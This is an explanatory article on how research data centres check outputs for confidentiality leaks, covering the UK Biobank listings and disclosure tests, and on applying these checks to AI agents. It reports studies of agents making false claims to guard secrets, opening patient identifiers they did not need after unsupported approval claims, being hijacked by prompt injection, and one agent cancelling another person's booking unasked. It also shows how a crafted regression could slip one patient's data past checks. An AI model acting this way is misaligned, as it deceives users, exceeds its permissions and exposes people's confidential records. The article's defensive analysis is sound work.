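# Checking the outputs of untrusted analysis code: what secure research data centres can teach about AI agents

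## How research data centres let outsiders analyse confidential records

Microdata are records about individual people, households or firms, with one row for each. A row might hold one person's earnings and tax for a year, one patient's prescriptions, or one factory's sales and payroll. Statistical agencies collect these records through censuses and surveys, and receive many more from other public bodies. The public mostly sees aggregate tables. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, uses microdata to produce aggregate figures and gives access to the records themselves only for scientific purposes.

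Researchers often need individual records rather than summary tables. A table of average earnings by region cannot show whether people who took a training course earned more five years later than similar people who did not, because that requires following individuals. In *Five Safes*, a paper on how to design access to research data, Desai, Ritchie and Welpton mention studies of the long-term effects of drugs, comparisons between schools, and re-offending rates that show charities whether their rehabilitation programmes work. They think data collected by a public body are most valuable when as many researchers as possible can use them.

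But the same bodies have also promised secrecy. Survey offices normally guarantee it explicitly, and people who file a tax return or see a doctor take it for granted. The US Census Bureau also warns in *The Researcher Handbook* (2026) of the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers that people are less likely to answer if they think their answers might be disclosed, whether or not any have been.

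An agency can remove or blur identifying details until nobody in the records is recognisable, then release the file, as Eurostat does with some of its data. But blurring destroys detail, and the most detailed files can't be made safe to release and still be useful, according to *Remote access issues*, a chapter of sdcTools' handbook for statistical offices. So the offices kept those files and brought researchers in to analyse them.

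### A closed room with one way out

A research data centre is a closed computing environment where approved outsiders analyse confidential microdata. People in Britain more often call it a "trusted research environment" or "secure data environment". The first centres were rooms on the premises of statistical offices. Staff installed the software and data on computers that ideally had no internet, email or way to use a memory stick, and somebody supervised the researchers. Researchers disliked the travel, even in a country as small as the Netherlands, and many centres now let at least some of them connect remotely. The United States had 37 centres in February 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers* page. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) counted 868 current projects in its Secure Research Service in July 2026.

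Most centres work in broadly the same way. In *Understanding output checking* (2020), a report for Eurostat, Green, Ritchie and Smith take Eurostat's own centre in Luxembourg as typical. The researcher visits the centre and gets full access to data with only basic protection. They write whatever analysis code they like and produce their statistics inside. To take a result away, they notify the centre's manager, who checks it against a set of guidelines and then releases or refuses it.

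Anything meant to leave the data centre is an output, including tables, graphs, regressions, text, scripts and trained models (though ONS does not let trained models out). A review called the output check decides whether an output may leave, and people in the field often call the point where it happens an airlock. The check is meant to prevent disclosure, which means learning something confidential about an identifiable person, firm or group from an output. Green and colleagues give two examples of how an ordinary statistic could cause disclosure. A table might reveal that one person with unusual characteristics has a rare illness. Or it might show that every respondent in some group has taken illegal drugs, so anyone who knows that a neighbour in that group took part in the survey learns that the neighbour has taken them, without having to pick out the neighbour's row.

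### The Five Safes

Before a result reaches the airlock, the agency has made several other decisions about who may do what. These decisions are easy to confuse. A data owner who hesitates over a project may actually be worried about the computer system or the researcher. In 2003, statisticians at the UK office developed a framework, now called the Five Safes, to separate these questions. They first used it to describe their own data centre, the Virtual Microdata Laboratory. The questions in the table below follow Desai and colleagues, and the last column gives current British practice.

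| Control | Question | What ONS does |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use of the data appropriate? | Reviews each proposal for ethics, feasibility and public benefit, and seeks the data owner's approval |
| Safe people | Will the researchers use the data properly? | Asks for a suitable degree or three years of quantitative experience, then training and a test |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | Allows access only from approved places in the UK, and monitors it continuously |
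| Safe data | Is there a disclosure risk in the data themselves? | De-identifies the records before anyone sees them |
| Safe outputs | Could the results disclose anything? | Checks results before they leave |

The first four take a good deal of effort. According to ONS, the median project in the year to September 2026 took 50 working days from application to approval, and the median wait for the data after that was another 17. Full accreditation lasts five years, and researchers must pass the test again to renew it. Some researchers can work from home. Others must go to a safe room or book a SafePod, a metal box on a university campus that is about a third of the size of a shipping container and has a biometric lock and a camera. Where they can work depends on the most restricted dataset in the project and on their employer's security arrangements.

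"Safe" is a matter of degree, and an agency can relax one control if it tightens another. Desai and colleagues repeat a colleague's comparison of the controls to the sliders on a graphic equaliser. For example, Ritchie (2024), in *Home and remote access*, a review of British practice, describes how the UK statistics office let researchers work from home, a somewhat riskier setting, and asked their employers for additional commitments in return. He found no reported breach of confidentiality as a result of home working.

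Agencies also differ in how much output they check, and a few check none. When Green and colleagues compared practices in 2020, the European Central Bank and the Belgian and Swedish statistical offices checked nothing and trusted researchers to have learned the guidance. The Bank asked its researchers to accept permanent responsibility for any harm, including accidental harm. Denmark checked everything from inexperienced researchers and took random samples from the rest. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Eurostat were among those that checked every output. Desai and colleagues argue for checking on the grounds that even competent, well-intentioned researchers make mistakes.

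### Seeing the data, or only sending code

Researchers who do not travel to a centre reach the data in two ways. With a remote desktop, the researcher works on the agency's server through a window on their own screen. According to sdcTools, only screen images from the server reach the researcher's computer, and the system blocks copying from the window to the hard disk. The researcher can still browse the rows, notice an odd value, correct the code and run it again, just as they could at the centre.

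In a remote job system, researchers have no direct access to the records. They study a description of the dataset, write a script and submit it, and the agency runs it and returns the results. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, works this way for some of its data. According to its *Off-site access Controlled Remote Execution (CRE)*, it gives researchers files with the same structure as the originals but no real values to write their code against.

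In the older form of the system, staff check each script before running it and check the results afterwards. In the script, they look for commands that would list individual records or, less obviously, print the residuals of a regression. A residual is the gap between a record's actual value and the value the model predicts for it, so a list of residuals has one entry per record. The process is slow for both researchers and staff, because statisticians seldom find the right model at the first attempt and staff have to check every script without knowing which ones will end up in a paper. Ritchie knew of only one remote job system in Britain in 2024, the health data platform OpenSAFELY. Germany's Institute for Employment Research combines the approaches: every contract for a visit or a remote desktop also includes job submission, according to the institute's *Data usage with JoSuA (Job Submission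 Application)*.

The output check can cover more in a remote job system than at a remote desktop. A person at a remote desktop can memorise a number or copy it onto paper, and no airlock will catch it. The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers therefore forbid researchers to take handwritten notes out of the room. They also forbid them to put an uncleared result into an email from memory, even to Census Bureau staff and even if they are sure it would pass. In a remote job system, researchers see nothing of the real data except the returned output, so they have nothing else to remember.

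### One request, from analysis to release

An economist studying factory closures at one of the US centres, for example, has Special Sworn Status from the Census Bureau. If she discloses confidential information, she faces the same penalties as the Bureau's own employees: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Her duty of confidentiality lasts for life. She sits at a thin client, a terminal with no hard drive, and uses Stata, SAS or R on Bureau servers outside the building, where the confidential files are kept.

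After some months she has a regression she wants to publish. The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026), guidance for users of English education records, describes less final reasons for wanting results, such as continuing the work outside or showing it to a supervisor or funder. The Census Bureau strongly discourages requests for intermediate results. Early tables tend to be detailed and based on small samples that will change again, which adds risk and takes up reviewers' time.

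Her request has three parts: the results, a memo that describes them and the samples behind them, and a file of supporting statistics for the reviewer. The reviewer could not check the results without these statistics, because a regression coefficient alone gives little indication of how many firms it is based on. For business data, the Bureau sets a minimum number of firms and of establishments for each sample, and limits how concentrated a sample may be in a few large ones. It also requires counts for implicit samples. If she reports one figure for all factories and another for those that survived, the factories that closed are an implicit sample, even though she reported no figure for them.

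A disclosure avoidance officer and an administrator of the research data centres must both examine and approve the results. They reject requests that fall outside the approved project or are poorly documented, even if the numbers are harmless. Some of the numerical limits they apply are confidential. Very large requests also go to a Disclosure Review Board. The Bureau keeps a running count of what each project has taken out, so a researcher cannot avoid the board by splitting a large request into small ones. Approved results arrive by email. The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers tell researchers to allow at least six weeks for this process. Reviewing a script alone typically takes a week or more, and researchers who need only the sign and statistical significance of an estimate can use a faster route.

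The wait can be shorter elsewhere, as at HBS (2026), a health data service in Northern Ireland that sets a maximum of 20 working days for most final outputs. In the British centres, two expert staff typically check each output before release, according to DARE UK's *SACRO*, which outlines a project to automate part of the work. The project is a response to the expense and queues that these checks create.

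Some centres may release a result that fails their standard test, while others allow no exceptions. For English education records, a table fails the standard test if any count of people is below 10. The researcher can then argue that the low count reveals nothing confidential, and the Department for Education may permit its release, but researchers should ask only when the figure is vital to their work.

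### When the analyst is an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that plans its work, writes and runs code, and returns results with little human direction. Suppose a hospital gives one access to its patient records and asks why some wards discharge people later than others. The agent opens the files, writes a script, fixes it when it fails, tries several comparisons, and returns a table, a chart and a page of explanation.

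The hospital is now in roughly the same position as the statistical office. Code that nobody has fully read has run on confidential records, and something must decide which output to release. The economist wrote her own programs, and the Census Bureau can ask for them along with the logs, but its reviewers judge her request mainly by the results and the counts behind them. They do not retrace every step of several months' exploration. With an agent, nobody may know the code even as well as the economist knew hers. The agent is also more like a remote desktop user than someone who submits jobs, because it can read the rows, and anything it has read could appear in its output. The hospital can restrict the task, remove names from the records and cut off the network, much as a data centre does, but it cannot swear the agent in.

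Research data centres designed their checks for honest people who make mistakes. It is unclear how much of their practice would still work with an AI agent in the researcher's place. An agent's outputs may leak data or carry content that their reader does not see, and they arrive in far greater numbers than any centre has had to handle.

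## What an output check has to stop

Confidential records can leave a research data centre because someone makes a mistake, takes a shortcut or steals them. An output check is much better at stopping mistakes than theft.

Mistakes are also the most common problem. A researcher may send out a table without noticing that one cell describes a single person, or attach a log file and forget that an early command printed some of the records in it. UK Biobank, a British health study with 500,000 participants, has had a persistent problem of this kind. Journals commonly ask authors to publish their analysis code, and some authors who post theirs on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, post participants' data with it. An Oversight Committee described the problem in a report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June.

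A researcher who takes a shortcut knowingly breaks a rule to save trouble, without wanting to reveal anything. Lending a colleague a login is a shortcut if the colleague only wants to run a regression before their own approval comes through. In deliberate extraction, someone uses the analysis as cover for taking the records or looking up a particular person.

Principles-based checking uses rules as strict starting points, but a trained checker may approve an output that breaks them or refuse one that meets them. This approach assumes that researchers want to produce good statistics. Its advocates accept that a determined insider could disguise confidential information as part of an ordinary, complicated result, and they think any other kind of output check would struggle too. They expect that a check designed to catch such people would have no realistic chance of success and would make checking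 far slower and more expensive. They would rather deal with malice when a centre decides whom to admit. A centre that still considers an attack likely should read users' code and activity logs, which it would need anyway as evidence in a disciplinary case.

This was a reasonable bet given the record at the time. In 2015 the same advocates knew of no academic researcher who had maliciously broken confidentiality rules. They knew of many who had made mistakes and a smaller number who had ignored procedures for convenience. But a centre that does not look for disguised data will not find much of it, so the lack of known malicious cases is weaker evidence than it seems.

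### Leaks and hidden payloads

All of these examples involve a leak, which means confidential information leaving in an output, by accident or design. An output can also do harm through a hidden payload, which is content that the reader does not see and that carries information out or affects the person or program that opens the file. A hidden payload that carries information out is also a leak.

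Data centres have had little reason to think about hidden payloads. The economist at the US centre makes tables to take home and read herself, so she is unlikely to plant anything in them that would harm their reader. An AI agent writes for somebody else, and the reader may even be another program, such as a second agent that summarises the first one's findings. A sentence that a person would skip over could act as an instruction to that program. Limiting the form an output may take protects against this better than more careful reading, which helps little.

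The harm can also start outside the agent. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents that work with data, describes research on prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source hijacks an agent and makes it send out information it can see. In a hospital, that text might be in a free-text note in a patient's record. The person who wrote it may never have applied for access to any data, so even careful vetting of researchers would not have stopped them.

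### The UK Biobank listings

In April 2026, UK Biobank discovered that people were offering its participants' records for sale online. UK Biobank had most of the controls of a research data centre but no output check.

UK Biobank recruited its participants between 2006 and 2010 and opened their data to researchers in 2012. At first, approved researchers downloaded the data to their own computers. The files contained no names, addresses or other direct identifiers, and the researchers' institutions signed a contract to keep the files secure and delete them at the end of the project. Genome sequences were too large to send out, so in 2021 UK Biobank opened an online platform where researchers could analyse them. In mid-2024 it made the platform the normal route to all its data.

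UK Biobank marked the files it supplied on the platform as non-downloadable. But researchers need to take their results away, so the platform let them download files they had created. Nobody checked whether these files held results or copies of participants' records. Policy forbade researchers to pass off participants' records as results, and their training covered this rule. When UK Biobank described its arrangements in terms of the Five Safes, it listed its review of researchers' publications under "safe outputs", although a publication appears long after the files behind it have left the platform.

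The lack of an output check was known. UK Biobank had agreed with the government and NHS England in 2025 that family doctors' records would stay off the platform until a check existed, and it was already buying an automated one. In March 2026, campaigners wrote in medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment, "seemingly without output checking".

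On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer marketplace. Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could already download, but three seemed to offer records of individual participants.

One of the three listings advertised data on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. UK Biobank approached the seller as a potential buyer, got screenshots and matched them to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said a postgraduate from outside the project had used a registered colleague's credentials to export the data, then put them up for sale. A monitoring company got a sample from another seller, and UK Biobank traced it to a project at Tongji Hospital.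 The lead researcher there blamed a temporary employee, who had also used a registered researcher's account.

The remaining listing offered code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of identifiers that UK Biobank had supplied to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The project's lead researcher got details of the dataset from the seller and said it was not the one the hospital had received. UK Biobank analysed a copy and found that the dataset had been supplied to a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. By June nobody had explained how the seller came to advertise one project's data with identifiers from another.

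UK Biobank believes that in all three cases the people involved modified the data before exporting them from the platform. The Committee warns that this account relies heavily on what the hospitals and lead researchers said, with little opportunity to verify it. The Committee also does not know the sellers' motives or who stood to benefit.

UK Biobank asked the government for help on 20 April, and Alibaba removed the listings. On 23 April, the day a minister told the House of Commons about the listings, UK Biobank closed the platform to all researchers and stopped all running analyses. It also banned four hospitals. It believes that nobody bought data through the listings, and it knows of no participant who has been re-identified without their cooperation. But in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet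 Institute points to a Guardian demonstration that two facts about a participant can be enough to find them in leaked data.

The closure lasted much longer than UK Biobank had expected. It first told researchers that the platform would return in early May. It later announced in *UKB-RAP* that researchers would come back in stages from September and would at first be unable to download any results. On 22 October the chief executive announced that an independent security company had confirmed the platform met its security requirements. In mid-November, UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and national health data bodies to let researchers back in, according to the Chinese news report *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (Caixin, 2026).

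### What a check would have caught

The Committee expects that an output check will stop UK Biobank data from being exported this way again. That is probably right for the exports that happened, because a file with a row for every participant looks nothing like a regression table, and a checker who opened it would have refused it. The people who exported the data only had to get past a system that blocked the original files but let researchers' own files through. If they had also had to get past a checker, they might have disguised the data more carefully, and principles-based checking is not guaranteed to catch that.

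An output check would not have stopped the use of borrowed accounts, because the request would have come under the name of an approved researcher on an approved project, and a checker mainly judges the file. Nobody has established whether the account holders lent their logins knowingly. If they did, their shortcut made someone else's theft possible. In either case, UK Biobank's background checks on its researchers gave no protection, because it had never checked the people using the accounts. This is a problem for any approach that relies mainly on choosing the right people to prevent malice.

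UK Biobank also failed to notice the exports. The company that ran the platform looked for suspicious activity, such as unusual downloads, only after the event. A contractor routinely searched the internet and the dark web, but neither company alerted UK Biobank to the listings. An independent risk expert appointed by the Committee thought UK Biobank might never have known about the listings without the anonymous email. An output check that kept a copy of every released file, with the name of whoever requested it, would have made the exports much easier to trace. Without those records, UK Biobank had to get backup logs going back to mid-2024 from the platform company. In June it was still reviewing them and warning that they might be incomplete.

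Finally, an output check cannot retrieve data that have already left the platform. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted their downloaded data after their contracts ran out. About 1,200 projects still legitimately held downloaded data in April 2026. The project at the Second Xiangya Hospital had an older copy, which somebody could have sold without using the platform. Rocher says that UK Biobank's data have leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year. A check on the platform would not have stopped people from posting files they had downloaded years before. Rocher would prefer remote job systems such as OpenSAFELY.

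### What agents reveal under pressure

An AI agent can make all the mistakes that a researcher can, but it is less clear how often it will break a rule it has been given. Some of the best evidence comes from a simulated office in *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), where four fictional employees left their AI agents to divide up work on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had each told colleagues privately that they would not work with Bob, who had repeatedly harassed them. Their agents could read those messages. Either Alice or Carol had to take the task with Bob, and another agent, which chaired the discussion, kept asking what the real obstacle was.

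An agent in this position could not be honest, keep the secret and get its employee the other task unless its rival gave way. The experimenters varied how firmly they told the agents to protect confidences, and ran each of seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) ten times at each level. Each run had two agents, Alice's and Carol's, making 140 agents per level. With no instruction about confidentiality, 99 of the 140 revealed that their employee wanted to avoid Bob. A general instruction not to reveal or hint at anything private reduced this to 41, and a strong, specific one reduced it to 2.

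| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Revealed that the employee was unprepared for the other task | Made a false claim | Misled without a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 25% | 21% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 12% | 29% | 47% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 16% | 28% | 41% |

So a clear instruction can prevent nearly all leaks of the secret it is meant to protect. It did much less to stop leaks of another fact Alice had discussed in the same private conversation, that the employee was badly prepared for the task without Bob. The agents treated this fact as appropriate to share. A data centre has the same difficulty with instructions, because it can't list in advance every fact its records might reveal.

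The agents' own checks were also poor, because they missed indirect identification. Before posting, an agent typically made sure that its message did not name Bob or describe an incident. It then wrote something like "the pairing on that ticket is a hard constraint for me", usually in a channel that Bob could read. Bob's job tied him to that ticket, so his colleagues could work out that the message was about him. A table without names can identify a patient in a similar way.

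Under firmer instructions, though, agents made more false claims when they had a secret to protect, mostly about whose skills suited which task. Under the general instruction, 41 agents made such claims, and 20 of them had first acknowledged in their written reasoning that the claim was false. Eighteen of those 20 then argued themselves out of the doubt. Adding an instruction never to lie did not help. In a test with five of the models, 30 of 100 agents made false claims with that instruction and 28 of 100 without it.

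This matters because the checker depends on the analyst's description of the output, such as the memo that accompanies each request at the US centres. An agent can also write a fluent memo, but a checker would need to confirm it against the code and the data before relying on it.

The percentages will not carry over to a hospital or a statistical office. Taraz and colleagues tested a single scenario, designed to bring honesty and secrecy into conflict, and they do not claim that their rates apply elsewhere. The two agents in each run also influenced each other, and results differed between models. Claude Opus 5 made explicit false claims in 4 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 20. But an agent in a hospital can face the same kind of pressure when a user asks for figures for a very small ward, which the agent may have to refuse to give.

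Agents take shortcuts outside simulations too. Taraz and colleagues describe a case from August 2026 in which a man asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found an unsecured way into the booking system and cancelled another member's reservation. The man had not asked it to do this, and the agent could not undo the cancellation.

### Access that never shows in the output

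An agent can also look at records it does not need for its task and then leave them out of its answer. This is improper access without disclosure, and an output check would not detect it.

*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) measured how often this happens with medical agents. The researchers planted unique marker strings among the identifying details in 100 synthetic patient records, then gave five models clinical questions, only some of which required a patient's identity. The system logged each time an agent opened the identifying details for a question that did not need them. The researchers counted the case as a leak if a marker appeared in the answer and as silent access if none did. They ran 374,000 trials, with four levels of policy on when to open the details and seven wordings of the request.

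Three of the models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus, opened identifying details unnecessarily at every policy level. Depending on the model, they did so in 14% to 97% of trials under the loosest policy and 1% to 7% under the strictest. Even then, 48% to 93% of these look-ups, depending on the model, left no marker in the answer, so someone who read only the answers would have missed them.

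The other two models did better. GPT-5.5 made no unnecessary look-ups under the two strictest policies, and Claude Opus 4.8 made none at all. But under one of the stricter policies, Claude skipped 15% of the look-ups its task required. Unnecessary look-ups did not clearly improve the answers of the models that made them.

The wording of the request made a large difference. With any real policy in place, the three weaker models opened identifying details in about 1% of trials or fewer when the user simply asked the question. That rose to between 43% and 76% of trials when the user claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved the access. Under the strictest policy, all the remaining silent access came from requests where the user claimed approval or told the agent to ignore the policy.

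This problem is less acute with human researchers at a data centre, because the centre expects them to browse the records. An agent that works directly on a hospital's live records may have permission to open far more of them than any one question requires. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the log of what an agent opened as well as reading its answers. They also tested a second check that decided, before each look-up, whether the task needed it. With DeepSeek's model, this cut silent access from 3.7% of trials to almost nothing. The check used the same definition of necessity that Lee and colleagues had used to label the tasks, so it would probably do worse on a real ward.

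Silent access also matters because the information may come out later by another route. Lahjouji and Colaco list several places besides the final answer where an agent can leak information: the queries it sends, the intermediate results it handles, the notes it saves to memory, and its messages to other agents. Something it stores while working for one user can appear in its work for another. Staff at a data centre with a single airlock know where to check, but information may leave an agent by several routes. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, any record it reads is sent there before it starts writing its answer.

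### What to assume about an agent

Anyone who checks an agent's outputs has to allow for mistakes, and the simulated office and the gym booking are good reasons to allow for shortcuts as well. The case for assuming deliberate extraction is less direct, because there is little evidence that agents set out to steal data on their own initiative. Taraz and colleagues cite research in which models rarely schemed without prompting, and note that the largest real incidents of 2026 involved agents that already had an adversarial task, such as a cybersecurity test.

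Even so, I think the checker has to assume intent, because the intent can come from someone other than the agent. Outsiders needed a registered researcher's account to get at UK Biobank's data, but with an agent they may only need to get it to read some text. In Lee and colleagues' trials, an unsupported claim of approval was enough to make three models open records they did not need. An agent that obeys a planted instruction has no bad motive to discover, but its output may still be the work of someone who wants the records.

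The reasons for trusting researchers do not apply to agents either. The economist could lose her career and go to prison if she discloses what she has seen. Data centres can train her and expect her to remember the training next year. None of this deters an agent. It may deter the person who sets the agent's task, and a centre can still vet that person.

Advocates of principles-based checking would object that a check designed to stop malice is slow, expensive and likely to fail. That objection is reasonable if the check consists of a person reading finished outputs. But their alternative, looking at code and logs, suits agents rather well. A data centre cannot record what a researcher has memorised, but it can record every command an agent runs and every record it opens, limit both in advance, and wipe the agent's memory between tasks. UK Biobank's experience suggests that somebody also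 needs to read those logs without waiting for an anonymous email to prompt them.

How much of this checking a centre needs depends on the agent's work. An outsider has little opportunity to influence an agent that computes a fixed set of averages from numerical columns for a member of staff. If the agent reads free-text medical notes and answers questions from the public, outsiders have plenty of opportunity to influence it, and its operator should treat every output as something a thief may have helped to write.

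## Testing a statistical result for disclosure

A checker first sorts the results in the economist's request by type. They might include a table of factory closures by region, the average turnover in each industry, and a regression of closures on energy prices. The regression needs very little checking, but the tables need much more. The checker looks for small counts, cells in which one firm dominates or everybody has the same characteristic, and earlier outputs that somebody could subtract from these tables.

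### Safe and unsafe statistics

A statistic is safe if its mathematical form carries almost no disclosure risk, whatever the data. For an unsafe statistic, somebody has to show that the particular result is harmless.

Ritchie (2011), in *Statistical disclosure detection and control in a research environment*, first circulated in 2007, arrives at this distinction by showing how a simple rule accumulates exceptions. The rule requires at least five observations behind every cell in a table. This is too strict for some transformed figures, such as output per worker, because nobody could work out a firm's survey answers from them, so the rule needs an exception. But growth in output per worker may itself be commercially sensitive, so the exception needs an exception, and then another in case the firm has already published the same information in its accounts. The final rule depends on phrases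 like "not easily available", which somebody has to interpret each time.

He proposed looking at the formula behind a statistic rather than the data. Researchers produce many different results but use fairly few formulas, and statisticians only have to study each formula once. The current classification comes from *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023), which he wrote with the British project to automate part of the work. It sorts 110 statistics into 14 classes, or "statbarns", each containing statistics with the same risks and remedies.

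| Class | Examples | Status | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies | Counts, percentages, pie charts | Unsafe | Small counts, cells of 0% or 100%, differencing |
| Linear aggregates | Totals, means | Unsafe | Small counts, dominance, differencing |
| Extreme values | Maximum, minimum | Unsafe | One person at the extreme, a limit that applies to everyone |
| Position | Median, percentiles | Unsafe, low risk | Too few people on either side |
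| Odds and risk ratios | How much likelier smokers are to fall ill | Unsafe, low risk | Small counts in the table behind the ratio |
| Survival tables | Patients still alive after each week | Unsafe, low risk | Few people at the start or end, unusually long survival |
| Coefficients of association | Regression coefficients, correlations | Safe | Too few observations, a table disguised as a model |
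| Hypothesis tests | t-tests, chi-square tests | Safe | Too few observations |
| Shape | Standard deviation, skewness | Safe | Too few observations, a standard deviation of zero |
| Mode | Most common value | Safe | Everybody having the same value |
| Non-linear concentration ratios | Herfindahl index | Safe | One contributor with nearly everything |
| Gini coefficient | Income inequality | Safe | Only one or two contributors |
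| Linked tables | Pupils within schools | Not yet analysed | Treat as unsafe |
| Clusters | Groups of similar patients | Not yet analysed | Treat as unsafe |

According to *Quantitative Data*, a web guide to output checking, there were still 14 classes in July 2025, 12 of them fully described. In the 2023 guide, Ritchie considered only one of the six safe classes, coefficients of association, to be confirmed. He considered the other five provisional and thought they needed substantial further work.

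Some statistics are unsafe to release because of what researchers usually publish beside them. An odds ratio does not identify anyone by itself, but a paper that compares disease in smokers and non-smokers will probably also give the size of each group and the total number of people who fell ill. A reader can combine these totals with the ratio to reconstruct every count in the table, including any small ones. The checker therefore asks for the table and tests those counts.

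A graph belongs in the same class as the numbers it displays. A scatter plot, for example, is effectively a table in which many cells contain one person. Exact values are usually harder to read from a picture, but some image formats, such as SVG, store every plotted value in the file.

### When a regression is really a table

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with several other things at once. One of its coefficients might be the extra pay that goes with another year of education among people of the same age. Each coefficient depends on all the records and on the other coefficients, so a reader can't work out one person's pay from a few coefficients. In *Analyzing the disclosure risk of regression coefficients*, Ritchie (2019) found that coefficients pose no substantive risk in realistic conditions.

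The first of two exceptions is a model with nearly as many coefficients as observations. Such a model fits the data almost perfectly, so anyone who knew a person's other characteristics could use the coefficients to calculate that person's outcome. Checkers therefore commonly require the residual degrees of freedom, which is the number of observations minus the number of coefficients, to be at least 10.

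The other exception is a saturated model, which uses only categories and includes every combination of them. Suppose a model of hourly pay starts at £15, adds £2 for men, subtracts £3 for part-time workers, and adds another £6 for part-time men. These four numbers give the exact average pay of four groups. Part-time men, for instance, earn an average of £15 + £2 − £3 + £6 = £20. If the data include only one part-time man, £20 is his exact pay. Adding a variable such as age would break this exact match.

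A checker should treat a saturated model as a table of averages and ask for the number of people in each group, which regression output does not normally include. Saturation is easy to miss. An exam in the SACRO team's training course included a saturated wage model, and the vast majority of candidates did not notice that it was saturated.

Even so, Ritchie calls regressions safe, because a genuine researcher would rarely produce a saturated model, and the model would probably reveal little if they did. His definition of a safe statistic explicitly excludes counterexamples constructed to cause a disclosure. That exclusion is reasonable for the economist, but not for an agent whose instructions may come from someone trying to steal data.

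Suppose an agent's model includes a variable that equals one for a single patient and zero for everybody else. The model will fit that patient's outcome perfectly, so anyone who knows the patient's values for the other variables can calculate the outcome from the coefficients. With 800 other patients and age among the variables, the model would pass both checks.

Ritchie accepts that people could manipulate a regression like this, but thinks they have no reason to. A researcher inside a data centre can already see the records, and in a remote job system the manipulation would be obvious from the code. But someone who sends questions to an agent may have no other way to see the records, and nobody will notice the manipulation in the code unless they read it.

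### The minimum count

The usual first test for unsafe statistics is whether each cell contains a minimum number of people or firms, called the threshold. The smallest threshold with a logical justification is three. If a cell for average income contains one person, the average is that person's income. If it contains two, either of them can work out the other's income by doubling the average and subtracting their own. With three, nobody can do this unless two of them share their figures.

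Most centres set a higher threshold, most commonly ten. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (Ritchie, 2022) traces the choice of ten to 2003, when the Virtual Microdata Laboratory at the UK statistics office raised its threshold from three. Its staff had run simulations, now lost, which suggested that the danger from differencing became negligible above about five. They chose ten because it seemed comfortably high and researchers would accept it. Other centres then copied them. Ritchie has seen trainers lose arguments when they tried to defend ten as though it had a statistical basis.

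Thresholds in British public-sector centres range from three to thirty. OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) raised the platform's threshold to seven and added a requirement to round counts. A higher threshold leaves a margin for error but also removes more results that would have harmed nobody.

The checker also has to count the right unit. In his 2011 paper, Ritchie gives the example of a British earnings survey that sampled employees but collected their details from employers. If everyone in a cell works for the same company, the cell reveals that company's pay, even if it contains many employees. Similarly, five people in one cell of a census table may all belong to one family.

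Percentages can hide small counts. If a table reports that 92% of 13 rural residents are white, exactly one resident is not, because 12 is the only whole number of people that gives 92%. A checker who sees only the 13 and the 92% may approve the table without noticing this count of one.

For a percentile, the number of people on each side of the boundary is what matters:

smaller of p and (1 − p) × number of people ≥ threshold

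Here p is the percentile as a fraction, such as 0.1 for the bottom tenth. In a dataset of 132 men and 80 women, the bottom tenth contains about 13 men but only 8 women. With a threshold of ten, the checker could release the 10th percentile for men but not for women. It doesn't matter how many people earn exactly the amount at the boundary. A maximum usually fails because only one person is at the top.

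### Dominance

A total can also reveal a contributor that is much larger than the rest, even if the cell passes the minimum count. This problem is called dominance. Suppose four firms in an industry have turnovers of £900 million, £60 million, £25 million and £15 million, and the economist's table gives their total, £1,000 million. The cell passes a threshold of three because it has four contributors.

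The second-largest firm can subtract its own turnover of 60 from the total. The remaining 940 belongs to the other three firms, so the largest firm's turnover is at most 940. Its true turnover is 900, so the second firm's estimate is only 4.4% too high. The error of 40 is the combined turnover of the two smallest firms, which is all that prevents the second firm from calculating the largest firm's turnover exactly.

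The p% rule tests whether the smaller firms hide the largest one well enough. If x₁ is the largest contribution, x₂ the second largest and so on down to xₙ, a cell passes when:

(x₃ + x₄ + … + xₙ) ÷ x₁ > p%

In this case (25 + 15) ÷ 900 is 4.4%, so the cell fails a 10% rule.

The second firm can learn more than this. If it knows that it is second and that there are four firms, it can work out that neither small firm has a turnover above 60, so the largest must have at least 820. If it guesses from its knowledge of the trade that the small firms turn over about 20 each, it will get exactly 900. The rule is based on the second firm because everyone else has less to subtract. The third firm would estimate 975, and an outsider who knew only the total would know only that the largest firm's turnover was below 1,000.

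Data owners choose p according to how close an estimate they can tolerate. *Ensuring the confidentiality of statistical outputs from the ADRN* (Lowthian and Ritchie, 2017), a guide for a British network of data centres, suggests 5% for data that are not very sensitive, 15% for moderately sensitive data and 25% for very sensitive data. The four-firm cell fails the test at all three values of p.

Another common test, the N,K rule, limits the share of the total that comes from the largest N contributors:

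(x₁ + … + x_N) ÷ total < K%

If N is 2 and K is 90, the four-firm cell fails again, because the two largest firms have 96% of the turnover. The two rules can give different results for the same cell. The SACRO guide gives an example of a cell with 20 contributors in which the smaller ones add up to about 13% of the largest, so it passes a 10% rule. But the top two have just over 90% of the total, so the cell fails the N,K rule.

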